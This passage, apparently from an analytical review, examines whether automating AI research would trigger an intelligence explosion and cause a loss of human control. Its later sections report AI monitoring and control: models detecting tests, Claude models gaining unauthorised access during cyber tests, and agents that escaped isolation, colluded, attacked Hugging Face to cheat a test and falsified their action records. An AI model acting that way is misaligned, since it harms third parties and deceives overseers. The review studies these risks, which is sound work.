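Ord also warns against reading too much into a measure that approaches infinity. If an AI system stops making mistakes on a set of tasks, the average time between its mistakes becomes infinite, but its success rate has only risen to 100 per cent. METR's time horizon has a similar weakness, because a model could have an infinite horizon on routine software tasks and still lack creativity or the ability to learn on the job.

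### How many researchers can work at once

A large workforce can speed up research only if its members can do useful work at the same time. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the example of a factory that makes robots. No number of today's engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test one round of improvements before starting the next. In the standard equation, however, enough researchers can make progress arbitrarily fast, even if they partly duplicate each other's work.

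Trammell adds a limit on how much research effort people and machines can usefully combine at any moment. This limit depends on what he calls parallelization technology, which includes simulators that allow many tests at once and software for coordinating teams of agents. If this technology improves at least as fast as the research workforce grows, the standard results still hold. If it improves more slowly than the workforce grows but faster than technology as a whole, an explosion still happens but takes longer. If parallelization technology can sustain only ordinary exponential growth, automation may speed up progress without making it accelerate indefinitely.

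In AI research, one cause of this limit is that many calculations in a training run depend on earlier ones. Extra chips let a company run more experiments side by side, but finishing each one sooner takes faster chips or better methods. The other cause is coordination, since a million AI researchers have to avoid repeating each other's work, learn from each other's results and combine what they find. Copies of one model are also too alike, and Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

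AI researchers would have some advantages over human ones, since they can start with the same knowledge, share code and experiment logs instantly, and work without years of training. Trammell expects this to bring a large one-time jump in how many can work together, and thinks developers should eventually be able to make AI teams more varied than human teams. He still expects automated research to produce a technological explosion, but he objects to inferring its timing from past rates of progress, because almost nobody has studied how the limit on parallel work changes. One way to measure that limit would be to give increasingly large groups of agents the same research problem for a fixed time and see when the extra agents begin to duplicate each other's work.

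### Where feedback is quick and where it is slow

A shortage of data could hold back AI progress even with plenty of researchers and chips. Leading models have already learned from much of the text on the internet, and Chan and colleagues report that the supply is on track to grow too slowly to support even the current pace of progress after 2028. People may also struggle to produce useful training examples for systems that outperform them.

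Developers have partly escaped this limit in mathematics and programming, where a model can make many attempts at a problem and learn from those that succeed. A computer can check a proof or run a program far faster than anyone can find out whether a drug works in patients. In biology, useful feedback is often slow, expensive and noisy, and adding AI researchers does not make cells grow faster.

Much of AI research is closer to programming than to biology, because an agent can change some code, run it and measure the result. But some changes take much more compute to test than others. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with tasks such as making a finished model run faster, where tests need little compute, and less with designing new models, where tests need more. Limited compute can therefore slow feedback as well as the search for new ideas.

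Experts disagree about how much past progress depended on new data. Cunningham and colleagues cite one argument that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data, and another that most of it helps models learn more from the data they have. If the second argument is right, a shortage of data would be less serious. Cunningham and colleagues think that filtering pre-training text probably gives a one-time gain, while AI might keep producing better practice tasks for later training.

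Slow feedback could also make an intelligence explosion uneven. Cunningham and colleagues think that, in the near term, AI progress is more likely to accelerate in narrow, easily checked skills than broadly. They add that a system built to improve narrow test scores might discover a much better way of learning, which could quickly spread the gains to other fields.

### If better software is not enough

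If the software loop stalled, AI could still accelerate its own progress by designing better chips, and AI-controlled robots could eventually build and run the factories that make them. In 2025, Davidson and colleagues estimated how likely progress would be to accelerate as each of these loops was added, assuming full automation and no obstacles such as regulation or war.

| What AI has automated | Chance that progress accelerates | Possible growth in effective compute |
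|---|---|---|
| Software research | About 50% | A trillion-fold (10^12) |
| Software and chip research | About 75% | 10^18-fold |
| Software, chip research and chip production | About 90% | 10^23-fold |

They call these numbers very rough. The higher odds for chip research rest on evidence that each doubling of research inputs has historically produced five doublings of computing power per dollar. This overstates what AI labour could do alone, because the inputs included much more than labour. The case for chip production is simpler. Twice as many robots can build twice as many robots and factories, and any improvement in robot design strengthens the loop. Scarce raw materials could weaken it, although innovation has more than made up for this in the past.

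Growth in hardware also makes the compute shortage less permanent than it looks in a model that considers only software. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year and that AI companies' revenue has been roughly tripling. Better AI can therefore help pay for more compute long before robots build any factories. More chips would allow more experiments, and new kinds of software that did not work at a smaller scale might become useful.

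Davidson and colleagues describe two ways AI progress could accelerate if software alone runs into limits. In the "bumpy" scenario, software rapidly improves about 1,000-fold and then slows, and a second acceleration begins later with help from hardware. In the "gradual" scenario, there is no software explosion. Progress starts at about the pace of 2020 to 2024 and speeds up as AI takes over chip design and production, until effective compute doubles every few months or faster. Significantly superhuman AI would then arrive only after long delays and a large industrial expansion.

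That expansion needs land, electricity and public consent as well as better AI. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition led companies to cancel at least 20 data centre projects in the United States in the first three months of 2026, and that cancellations over three years came to $85 billion. Such opposition would do little to slow a software explosion on chips that companies already own, but it could delay a hardware-driven one by years.

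## Whether faster AI progress would compress decades of technology

Even without these limits, an intelligence explosion would by definition compress only AI progress. The claim that it would also compress decades of progress in technology as a whole into a few years needs a separate argument. It is that broader compression that would put an explosion in the same class as the Industrial Revolution.

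AI might also improve at an ordinary pace and still speed up technology enormously once it can do most research. MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI will probably drive a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade, even if AI research never becomes a self-sustaining loop.

### The last century in ten years

MacAskill and Moorhouse ask what would have happened if people had made all the discoveries and inventions of 1925 to 2025 in the decade after 1925. On that timeline, astronauts would have landed on the moon in mid-1929, and about 200 days would have separated the discovery of nuclear fission from the first atomic bomb test. The Second World War would have lasted about seven months and the Cuban missile crisis 31 hours. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, wrote that a decision made within 24 hours would probably have been quite different and "filled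 with far more risks".

Faster technological progress would cause trouble because some things, above all people, wouldn't speed up with it. If everything sped up equally, history would run the same course in less time. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore offer a second version, in which technology changes as much as it really did over the hundred years, but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Institutions also have fixed schedules. In 2020 the US Food and Drug Administration held its key meeting on the Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results, possibly because the agency has to give at least 15 days' notice of such meetings.

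The second version is meant to show that decisions would get worse, but it also raises a problem for the first. The people who were too slow to make good decisions about the century's technology also had to build it, test it and learn to use it. Engineers, builders and test pilots who were awake for 100 minutes a day would not have reached the moon by 1969. Fitting a century of technology into a decade therefore requires AI to do much of that work as well as the thinking, or inventions would go unused.

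### The argument from research effort

Human research effort grows by about 4 per cent a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that AI research effort could grow at least 25-fold a year, because efficiency gains let the same chips run about ten times as many copies of a model each year, and the stock of chips for running models grows about 2.5-fold. This growth hardly affects the world's total research effort while AI's share is small, but at that rate, AI effort that started at 1 per cent of human effort would overtake it in about a year and a half. MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote in March 2025 that AI would probably match human research effort within two decades.

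To turn research effort into progress, they use the same equation that Chan and colleagues apply to AI software, but for the whole economy:

growth rate = α × E^λ / A^β

Here A is the level of technology, E is research effort, and α is a constant set to match today's growth. MacAskill and Moorhouse's footnotes set λ to 0.75 and β to 2.4, based on estimates for 1930 to 2015. With these values, having 100 times as many researchers speeds up progress only about 30 times, and each doubling of technology makes further progress about five times harder. The ratio λ/β is about 0.3. Technology in general therefore falls far short of sustaining its own acceleration, and the extra speed has to come from the growth of AI labour.

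The calculation goes as follows.

1. With researchers growing 4 per cent a year, technology grows 0.75 × 4 / 2.4 = 1.25 per cent a year. A century in a decade means ten times that, or 12.5 per cent.
2. Reaching the faster rate at once takes 21.5 times as much research effort, since 21.5^0.75 is about 10.
3. Staying there takes effort that grows 40 per cent a year instead of 4, because the easy ideas run out ten times as fast. Over ten years that is a further 29-fold increase.
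4. Multiplying the two gives a total increase of about 620-fold. If the effort rises steadily instead of jumping at the start, it has to double roughly every year.

In MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative scenario, a decade brings as much technological progress as more than 300 years at the normal rate. The scenario assumes that training runs stop growing and that AI's improvements to its own software never become self-sustaining. Algorithms still become 2.5 times more efficient each year, and the supply of chips to run them doubles, so research effort grows fivefold a year. After a decade, technology is about 50 times its starting level.

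In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse test a more pessimistic assumption, which they credit to Phil Trammell. Suppose researchers do the easily divided work first and are increasingly left waiting for experiments that must run one after another. Progress might then rise only with the logarithm of effort, so that each tenfold increase in effort adds the same amount. In this model, ten million times the effort gives a growth rate of 19.6 per cent, against a target of 15 per cent. They accept that "the case no longer seems clear", especially since this version leaves out the rising difficulty of finding new ideas.

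The 19.6 per cent rate is reached only at the end of the decade. If effort climbs steadily, the average rate is a little over half as high, and the decade brings about 70 years of progress. The table extends both models to other rates of growth. The first two entries under the main model are MacAskill and Moorhouse's results, and the others follow from their equations.

| Research effort grows each year | Increase over ten years | Progress in the main model | Progress in the harsher model |
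|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 1,000-fold | About 100 years | About 36 years |
| 5-fold (conservative) | 10^7-fold | Over 300 years | About 70 years |
| 25-fold (aggressive) | 10^14-fold | Over 600 years | About 130 years |

In the main model, technology can advance by a century in a decade without an intelligence explosion. In the harsher model, only the aggressive scenario reaches that pace, and it includes a self-sustaining software loop, which is an intelligence explosion or something close to one. How much an explosion would speed up technology in general therefore depends on how well research can be divided among very large numbers of workers, and there is little evidence about that at this scale.

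The conservative scenario is also less conservative than its name suggests. It assumes algorithms improve 2.5-fold a year for ten years while training runs stay the same size, although some past improvements worked only because training runs were growing. If efficiency stopped improving and only the number of chips grew, research effort would double each year. In the main model, that is just enough for a century of progress, with no margin for experiments.

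### Experiments, factories and robots

MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for experiments and equipment by assuming that a century of progress in a decade would take ten times more research effort than the equation implies. Their conservative scenario has a thousand times more research effort than this. But the tenfold allowance is a guess, and it treats slow experiments as something extra thinking can make up for, when adding researchers would not shorten a five-year trial.

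One of MacAskill and Moorhouse's two main replies is that overall progress depends on the average field rather than the slowest, so mathematics, computer science and computational biology could supply a century's worth of progress even if medicine made none. This works if progress means the number of new ideas, but less well if it means productivity, the quantity in their equation, which measures how much an economy produces with its workers and capital. A century of growth at 1.25 per cent a year makes an economy about three and a half times as productive, and no number of new theorems would do that unless people used them to make things. MacAskill and Moorhouse note the related problem that a sector can shrink as its productivity rises, and so count for less in the total.

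Their other reply, that AI could reduce the need for experiments, is more convincing. If experiments were the scarce resource, it would be worth devoting the equivalent of millions of years of human thought to designing each one and analysing the results. AI systems could also reuse old data and replace some physical experiments with simulations. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, has predicted more than 200 million structures. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that laboratories would have needed 80 years and 300 billion hours of work to find what it produced in one year. But AlphaFold sped up only one step, and biologists still have to find out what most of those proteins do and whether a drug can usefully act on them. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect its biggest contributions to come later.

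Turning ideas into goods takes factories, and today factories need people. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to remove this dependence on workers by designing and controlling robots that can do almost all skilled manual work, including making more robots. Output might then double every few years or even months. There is plenty of energy for this, since humanity uses energy equal to only about 0.01 per cent of the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

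They write that today's general-purpose robots are about as dextrous as an extremely drunk person, and they expect a fairly gradual start because people would have to build the first good robots. They argue that robots will get cheap by pointing to solar panels, whose price per watt has fallen more than 200-fold since 1976 while installed capacity grew more than 100,000-fold. Capacity doubled about 17 times in nearly half a century, and the price fell by roughly a quarter with each doubling. Robots would take about 17 years to follow the same path if their number doubled every year. For the industrial step to fit inside the decade, production would have to double about twice as fast, or robots would have to start much closer to an affordable price.

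### Mathematics in 2026

Mathematics is the closest thing to a test of how much AI can speed up progress in a field, because a computer can check a proof almost as soon as an AI system produces it. In September 2026, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. It is one of seven problems that each carry a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. Patel says the solution took 88 hours.

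In October OpenAI proved that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. Kagan-Kans (2026) explains in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* that this is half of another prize problem. A committee of five outside experts accepted the proof. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) add in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that OpenAI had not properly credited the human work the proof rests on.

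A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, followed on 20 November. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found it with Claude. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof with several checking programs the next day. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University also announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result on 20 November.

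AI can evidently shorten the time between asking a precise question and answering it, perhaps by decades. Nobody can say by how much, because we don't know when people would have proved the Riemann hypothesis on their own. The sample is also biased towards successes, since developers have little reason to publicise the famous problems their systems failed to solve. People were also still involved in the proof. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) describes how Alpöge started with an easier version of the problem and steered the work towards a setting in which he hoped to combine two ideas, while Claude made a crucial suggestion near the end.

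People's understanding has not kept up with AI's answers. No human-readable version of the Riemann proof exists. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that Alpöge's attempt to write one, which he called an "unreadable travesty of slop", passed 250,000 pages.

The effect on technology so far is close to zero. Mathematicians had already worked out many consequences of the Riemann hypothesis, physicists have used Yang–Mills theory for decades, and engineers still model airflow as they did in August. Only a few months have passed, so this may change.

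The result closest to a usable technology concerns the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies and is part of almost all audio, imaging and radio equipment. The standard method takes about n log n steps for n data points. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) describes AI-generated algorithms, published by OpenAI on 6 October, that need very slightly fewer. By 24 November, OpenAI had proved that the minimum, in the usual mathematical model of such calculations, is about n times the square root of log n (Maier, 2026, *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims...*).

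For a million data points, log n is about 20 and its square root is about 4.5. The new method would need between a fifth and a quarter as many operations if the constant factors that such theorems leave out were the same for both methods, but they may well be larger for the new one. Even if the saving is real, engineers would have to write the software, test it on chips and install it in devices that already work. AI took seven weeks to settle a question that had been open for about sixty years, but the practical gain might be anywhere from nothing to a few-fold improvement in one component.

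### Questions and answers

The philosopher Toby Ord argues in *Mathematics is Much More than Proof* that even the complete automation of proof would leave the deepest parts of mathematics undone. Eminent mathematicians once spent about half their working lives on numerical calculation, until computers took that over. Software then took over much of the manipulation of formulas. Proof is next, but someone still has to decide which questions are worth asking and invent new fields.

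Asking good questions is hard because there are so many bad ones. More mathematical statements could fit on a single line of a journal than there are particles in the observable universe. A machine that could prove any true statement in a microsecond would still run out of time before it reached an interesting one if it went through them in turn. Ord roughly measures the value of a question by treating a theorem as a yes-or-no question together with its answer. The answer contributes one bit of information, and the question contributes the rest.

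New fields can take even longer to arrive. Ord thinks someone could have explained the key ideas of curved and higher-dimensional geometry to Euclid in an afternoon by drawing in the sand, but nobody thought of them for another two thousand years.

Ord published this argument on 23 August, before the Navier–Stokes, Yang–Mills and Riemann results. Those results are consistent with it, because human mathematicians and physicists posed all three questions. They also suggest how compression could fade. AI systems may be working through a stock of good questions that people took centuries to build up. Once the stock runs low, progress would depend on how quickly people or AI systems can come up with new ones. Ord accepts that AI may soon learn to do this too, but he says there is very little evidence either way.

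Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without this ability, and that AI research needs it less than mathematics does. Mathematicians want to understand, so a new concept is often worth more to them than another settled conjecture. AI companies mainly want to know which methods work, so they would benefit enormously from the equivalent of working through random conjectures.

Much of medicine and engineering is similar in this respect. Patients want a drug that works, even if no one understands why, and the question is clear enough. But these fields lack the quick and cheap way to check answers that also made mathematics so easy to compress.

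### Proteins and medicines

In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* that its general-purpose models could design new proteins by reasoning and writing code, a task normally left to specialised biology models. Laboratory tests found evidence that proteins based on the designs bound to all five intended targets. Specialised models helped supply the sequences and choose the candidates. About 11 per cent of the designs bound to their targets, according to *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets*, a UA.News summary of a report in *Nature*.

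An 11 per cent success rate could be very useful to anyone who can test hundreds of designs at once, but nearly nine in ten designs failed, and the model could not predict which ones. No program can check a protein design the way Lean checks a mathematical proof, so someone has to make the protein and test it. Binding is also only the first requirement for a medicine. It must then be safe and help patients, which a trial can establish only by giving it to people and waiting.

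Suppose a new drug takes three years to design and ten to test. If AI makes the design instant, the drug arrives after ten years instead of thirteen, only 1.3 times as fast. But suppose better designs also raise the share of candidates that pass their trials from one in ten to one in two. The same number of trials then produces five times as many medicines. None of these reaches patients in the first ten years, but after that they arrive at five times the old rate. Several decades' worth of medical research could therefore take place in a decade when patients see little change.

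Testing times are not fixed either. Regulators authorised the Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine less than a year after scientists published the genome of the coronavirus. Governments had spent heavily, the disease was so common that trials produced answers quickly, and researchers could draw on years of earlier work. Few diseases meet all three conditions. Still, the case shows that much of the usual delay comes from raising money, finding patients and waiting for meetings, which people can shorten when they make it a priority.

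In a lecture at the October 2026 meeting of the International Monetary Fund in Bangkok, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark told economists and officials that science as a whole would speed up in the coming years (Clark, 2026, reprinted in *Import AI 477*). For half a century, he said, countries had needed more and more researchers to find new ideas. He gave examples of AI changing this: viruses that researchers had designed from scratch with AI, AI-designed drugs now in trials, and AI systems operating laboratory equipment remotely.

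The last example is the most relevant to the problem, because automated laboratories would let AI run more of its own experiments. These examples show that AI contributes to many fields, not that any of them is moving faster overall. METR found that progress at Anthropic has doubled in speed, but there is no similar finding yet for any field outside mathematics and AI itself.

### AI as a normal technology

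Faster research would matter less if the main delays came after the research was done. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that this is the case. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, and they expect AI to change the economy as those did, over decades and under human control.

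Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish three stages that people often confuse. Invention produces new AI methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption happens when people and organisations use the products. Each stage has its own speed limit, so a breakthrough in invention does not automatically speed up adoption. Narayanan has since added a fourth and slowest stage, adaptation, in which whole industries reorganise around the technology.

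His main example is electrification. In his July 2026 conference address, *What will be left for us to work on?*, he describes how factory owners first replaced their big steam engines with electric power, left the rest of the factory alone, and gained little. The large gains came when they realised that electricity can go wherever a machine needs it, which let them rearrange the whole factory around the assembly line. That took 40 years, along with new ways of hiring and training workers and new labour laws. It was slow because nobody knew what a good electric factory looked like until people had tried many arrangements, and a better generator would not have helped them find out.

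Narayanan thinks software engineering is at the same point. AI has greatly sped up writing and debugging code, but he estimates that this was only about a third of the work. The rest includes finding out what customers need and understanding the finished product well enough to take responsibility for it. His team also found that the reliability of AI agents rose by only five or ten percentage points over roughly two years in which they became far more capable. If an agent that succeeds 70 per cent of the time always succeeds at the same tasks, a company can safely give it those tasks. But somebody has to check everything if it may fail unpredictably on any task.

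Many people can also use a technology without using it much. In slides for a World Bank event, Narayanan cites an early estimate that 40 per cent of American adults had used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of work hours.

### What Narayanan and Kapoor say about self-improvement

The diffusion argument would still hold in an intelligence explosion if the limits it describes really lie outside AI. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) wrote in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that it would hold even if AI began to improve itself, because an AI system cannot remove a limit in the outside world by improving its own design. In a passage that the technology publisher O'Reilly quotes, Narayanan also did not expect self-improvement to be "an exception to these patterns".

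He was more guarded in July 2026. He told the conference that the framework was correct "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", and gave self-improvement as an example of what might cause one. He also thought an AI company might achieve some form of self-improvement in the laboratory, but this did not worry him much. He sees self-improvement, humanlike AI, economic transformation and superintelligence as separate developments, none of which implies another. A superintelligence meant to cure cancer would still need clinical trials, which often take 10 to 15 years and thousands of patients. No amount of intelligence would be enough for some other tasks, such as forecasting the weather precisely a year ahead.

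In September Narayanan responded to Anthropic's chart showing how much of its research Claude leads. He warned against inferring faster progress from the delegation of tasks, or an intelligence explosion from faster progress. Companies whose AI wrote nearly all of their code had not seen output explode, and he expected the same in research. He thought people would keep doing the hard-to-specify work between tasks and so would remain the bottleneck, which he welcomed as a way for them to stay in control. He thought that control could break down in a fully closed loop, with no people in it, and proposed such loops as a target for regulation.

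METR's November report weakened one part of his argument, because delegating tasks to AI does seem to have sped up progress at Anthropic, at least on well-specified work. The rest of his argument is about what happens outside the AI companies, which the report does not bear on.

One reply is that AI might help people redesign a factory, which electricity could not do. A capable system could study how a company works, write software to connect its old systems, train its staff and simulate different ways of reorganising the company. New companies could also build around AI from the start and have nothing to reorganise. A 40-year delay therefore looks too long. AI would do less to remove limits that exist because people want them, such as a hospital's legal responsibility for its patients or a town's right to refuse a factory.

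*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 response to the essay, objects that gradual effects do not make a technology normal, since a slow change can still be a change in kind. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept part of this, because they too expect AI to be transformative. But while slow diffusion is a reason to doubt that decades of technology would reach people within a few years, it is a much weaker reason to think that advanced AI will matter no more than electricity.

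### Uses that need little adoption

The most serious objection is that some uses of AI hardly depend on adoption. An AI company can use its own models for research without finding customers, satisfying regulators or waiting for industries to reorganise, which helps explain how Anthropic could hand over so much of its research to Claude within months. Someone who uses a model to break into computers depends even less on others.

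The journalist Derek Thompson calls the original essay one of the best and wisest things he has read about AI and agrees that jobs are changing slowly, but he disagrees with it about risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Kapoor and Narayanan answered him in 2026 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention*. They grant that an attacker can do harm without going through the slow process of organisational adoption. Their case about misuse therefore rests on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a given ability and on how well society prepares.

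Kapoor and Narayanan are fairly optimistic about this. Automated tools have been better than people at finding software flaws for years, and although anyone could download them, they mainly helped defenders, who know their own systems best. Kapoor and Narayanan want governments to build on this advantage by paying for better defences, especially in schools, hospitals, power grids and small public agencies, instead of restricting which models companies can release.

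But those defences have to spread through the slow institutions that their theory describes. A hospital needs money, staff and time to find and fix its weak points, while an attacker needs a model and one unfixed weakness. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the US government has been poor at the sustained work this takes. Hospitals might keep up if AI abilities improved over years, but if the same improvement came in months, attackers could use it at once, while hospitals would have made little progress on their defences.

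Biological attacks are harder to carry out. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that an attacker still has to get materials and equipment and master skills that nobody has written down, and that governments can add obstacles now, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA. Physical constraints slow the making of a pathogen much as they slow the making of a medicine, but only the medicine also has to pass trials and win the trust of doctors and patients.

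## The argument that humans would lose control

Loss of control is the danger that AI systems will act against people who can no longer correct, restrain or shut them down. It differs from misuse, where an attacker who uses a model to break into a hospital, for example, is still in charge of the model. Chan and colleagues think that automating AI research would severely increase the risk of losing control, and that the worst outcomes include human extinction.

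### Six premises

With its unstated steps filled in, their argument comes to six premises.

1. As AI takes over AI research, people do less of it.
2. People therefore have fewer occasions to notice faults in AI systems, and they gradually lose the skill to recognise them.
3. Nobody can yet rely on AI systems to oversee other AI systems.
4. Some of the systems doing the research will be misaligned, meaning that they pursue aims their developers did not intend.
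5. A misaligned system that does AI research can shape its successors, so its faults may persist or get worse.
6. In an explosion, AI becomes far more capable before people find the fault, and by then they cannot correct it.

Only the sixth premise requires an intelligence explosion. The first two follow from automation, and all of the first five would still apply to a company that handed its research to AI but progressed at today's pace. Pistillo and colleagues say that the risk does not depend on an explosion, although one would increase it. They call the process in the fifth premise a "misalignment cycle", in which a misaligned system might, for example, corrupt its successor's training data or sabotage the tests that would have revealed the problem.

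Suppose a company takes four months to discover a hidden fault in a model. If it trains a new leading model once a year, the faulty one will probably still be its newest. If progress is twelve times as fast, those four months will bring four years' worth of progress at the old pace, and the company will have to correct a system that much more advanced than the one it studied. AI could speed up the investigation, but it might have the same fault.

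A company that discovers a fault late may still be able to shut the system down, restore an earlier model or train a new one. *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* (Lermen, 2026) describes a failure as unrecoverable only if the misaligned system is capable enough to resist correction and prevent its own replacement. The argument therefore depends on very capable systems as well as fast progress. Even without an intelligence explosion, such systems could arrive slowly and escape control, or people could gradually lose influence to them. But slow progress gives people more chances to catch a fault while the systems are still weak enough to stop.

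### How much there is to supervise

Lermen compares how much automated researchers would write with how much people could read.

1. 10,000 agents, each producing 1,000 tokens a second, produce 10 million tokens a second.
2. Over a day that comes to about 860 billion tokens, or roughly a trillion.
3. 1,000 people reading 250 words a minute for 40 hours a week read 600 million words a week, or roughly 100 million a day.
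4. A trillion divided by 100 million is 10,000.

To read everything, the company would need about 10 million full-time readers. With only 1,000, it would need summaries one ten-thousandth as long as the original, or ten words for a 100,000-word book. If the number of agents grew 3.3-fold a year, as fast as the world's stock of AI chips, the 1,000 readers would need summaries about one millionth as long as the original after four years, so ten words would have to cover a hundred such books.

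The speed that Lermen assumes for each agent looks too high. According to Pistillo and colleagues, when OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, about 10,000 agents generated 130 billion tokens in 88 hours. That is about 41 tokens a second per agent, a twenty-fifth of Lermen's figure. At that speed the ratio falls to about 400 to one, but the agents would still write far more than 1,000 people could read.

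Reading everything the agents write is also a stricter standard than anyone applies to human researchers. The head of a laboratory doesn't read every notebook, and much of the agents' output is routine code or failed attempts. But a laboratory head can rely on other scientists to notice errors and report fraud. If copies of the same model do the work and check it, they may all miss the same fault.

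Companies already rely on AI for most of the checking. In August 2026 Anthropic had about 30,000 agents working on research and engineering at any one time. On its most-used internal platform, AI monitors flag one or two of every thousand transcripts, or roughly 100,000 a week, and people read about 50 of those. If the company picked the 50 at random, a dangerous transcript that the monitors had correctly flagged would have a 1 in 2,000 chance of reaching a person. The real odds should be better because AI filters and summarises the flagged transcripts first, but they depend on how well the filter works. People will almost certainly never see a dangerous transcript that the monitors fail to flag.

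It is also unclear how reliable the human reviewers are. People who watch an automated process succeed repeatedly tend to stop double-checking it, and Lermen expects this to be worse in AI research because the work is hard to spot-check. Pistillo and colleagues found no published test of the human reviewers at any leading company. They suggest planting flaws in the agents' work and counting how many the reviewers miss, much as the US Transportation Security Administration tests airport screeners by projecting fake images of weapons onto their X-ray screens.

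Even quick detection may not stop a system promptly. In one incident that OpenAI disclosed, a monitor flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours.

### Whether AI can oversee AI

Many monitors read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. This gives an overseer more to inspect than the action alone. However, a model does not always write down the reasoning that determines what it does, and some researchers are developing models that reason in internal numbers instead of words. Lermen points out that an automated researcher told to make AI more efficient might adopt such a method, which would make its successors harder to monitor.

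Testing models before use has a similar weakness, because models can often detect that they are being tested. In Anthropic's evaluations of Claude Mythos Preview, the model's output mentioned being tested in about 1 per cent of transcripts, but probes of its internal activity found signs of this awareness in 29 per cent. Misaligned behaviour rose modestly when researchers suppressed the internal signal, so some of the good behaviour seems to have depended on the model recognising the test. Pistillo and colleagues also report that standard alignment tests failed to distinguish Anthropic's ordinary models from "Hacker-Opus", which researchers had trained to be misaligned.

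Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a case in which AI oversight both failed and helped. Anthropic used AI agents to search about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. While preparing material for METR, staff later came across a fourth in transcripts that the search had missed. Anthropic then scanned 481 million transcripts with simpler methods and had Claude review the 9.2 million that this scan flagged. Claude found the same four incidents and no others as severe. No team of people could review that many transcripts in a reasonable time, so none can check what Claude missed.

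Human mistakes contributed to those four incidents. The evaluators had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. The UK AI Security Institute deliberately enabled internet access in its own tests of Claude Mythos 5. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

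### The break-in at Hugging Face

The largest known incident of this kind began in early July 2026, when OpenAI started tens of thousands of AI agents on a test of hacking ability. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and organised joint projects to cheat on the test. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and gained access to private data.

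Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of the nonprofit Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the attack. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), concludes that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how their test was graded. An estimated 30 to 40 per cent of the programs in the test could not be broken into in the permitted way, and many of the agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. They soon found a general method, but seem to have believed that an automated grader would read their transcripts and disqualify them. OpenAI was not using a grader that read transcripts, and the agents could have got full marks by submitting the answers they already had.

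The agents' written reasoning shows they recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task. They joined because they expected it to help with the cheating and because they were generally inclined to help other agents. Some gave up their own chance of passing to gather information for the group. One agent directed hundreds of others but lost interest in Hugging Face once the attack turned up nothing useful for its task.

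As part of the plan, the agents also developed a way to falsify the record of their actions, and at least 7 per cent of the transcripts contained such falsifications. All the cases the investigators found were small, obvious tests. The agents were trying to fool the grader, and according to Greenblatt's (2026) summary, they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

The incident is good evidence that many agents can work together against their instructions without anyone planning it, and that they can escape an environment meant to contain them. It is much weaker evidence that AI systems want to escape human control. About 95 per cent of the agents were copies of one unreleased and unusually persistent research model, and their task was to break into software. The rest were copies of a released model whose cybersecurity safeguards OpenAI had switched off. Agents doing ordinary research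 might behave better.

The agents also did little to resist being stopped. Many of them, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped running at the same moment on 12 July, probably because an outside process ended them. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day, and some of these simply reported that their access had failed or waited for it to return. More capable agents with the same aim might foresee a shutdown and try to avoid it. The investigation could not test this, because it did not cover whether the agents would have behaved worse in other circumstances or how training had produced their behaviour.

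It did illustrate the problem of using AI for oversight. The transcripts were so long that Wijk and colleagues had to give most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, the released model that had taken part in the attack. The model produced over a thousand pages of analysis and made errors that went unnoticed for some time. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that it had lied to them but were not confident they would have noticed.

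### How cheating spreads between agents

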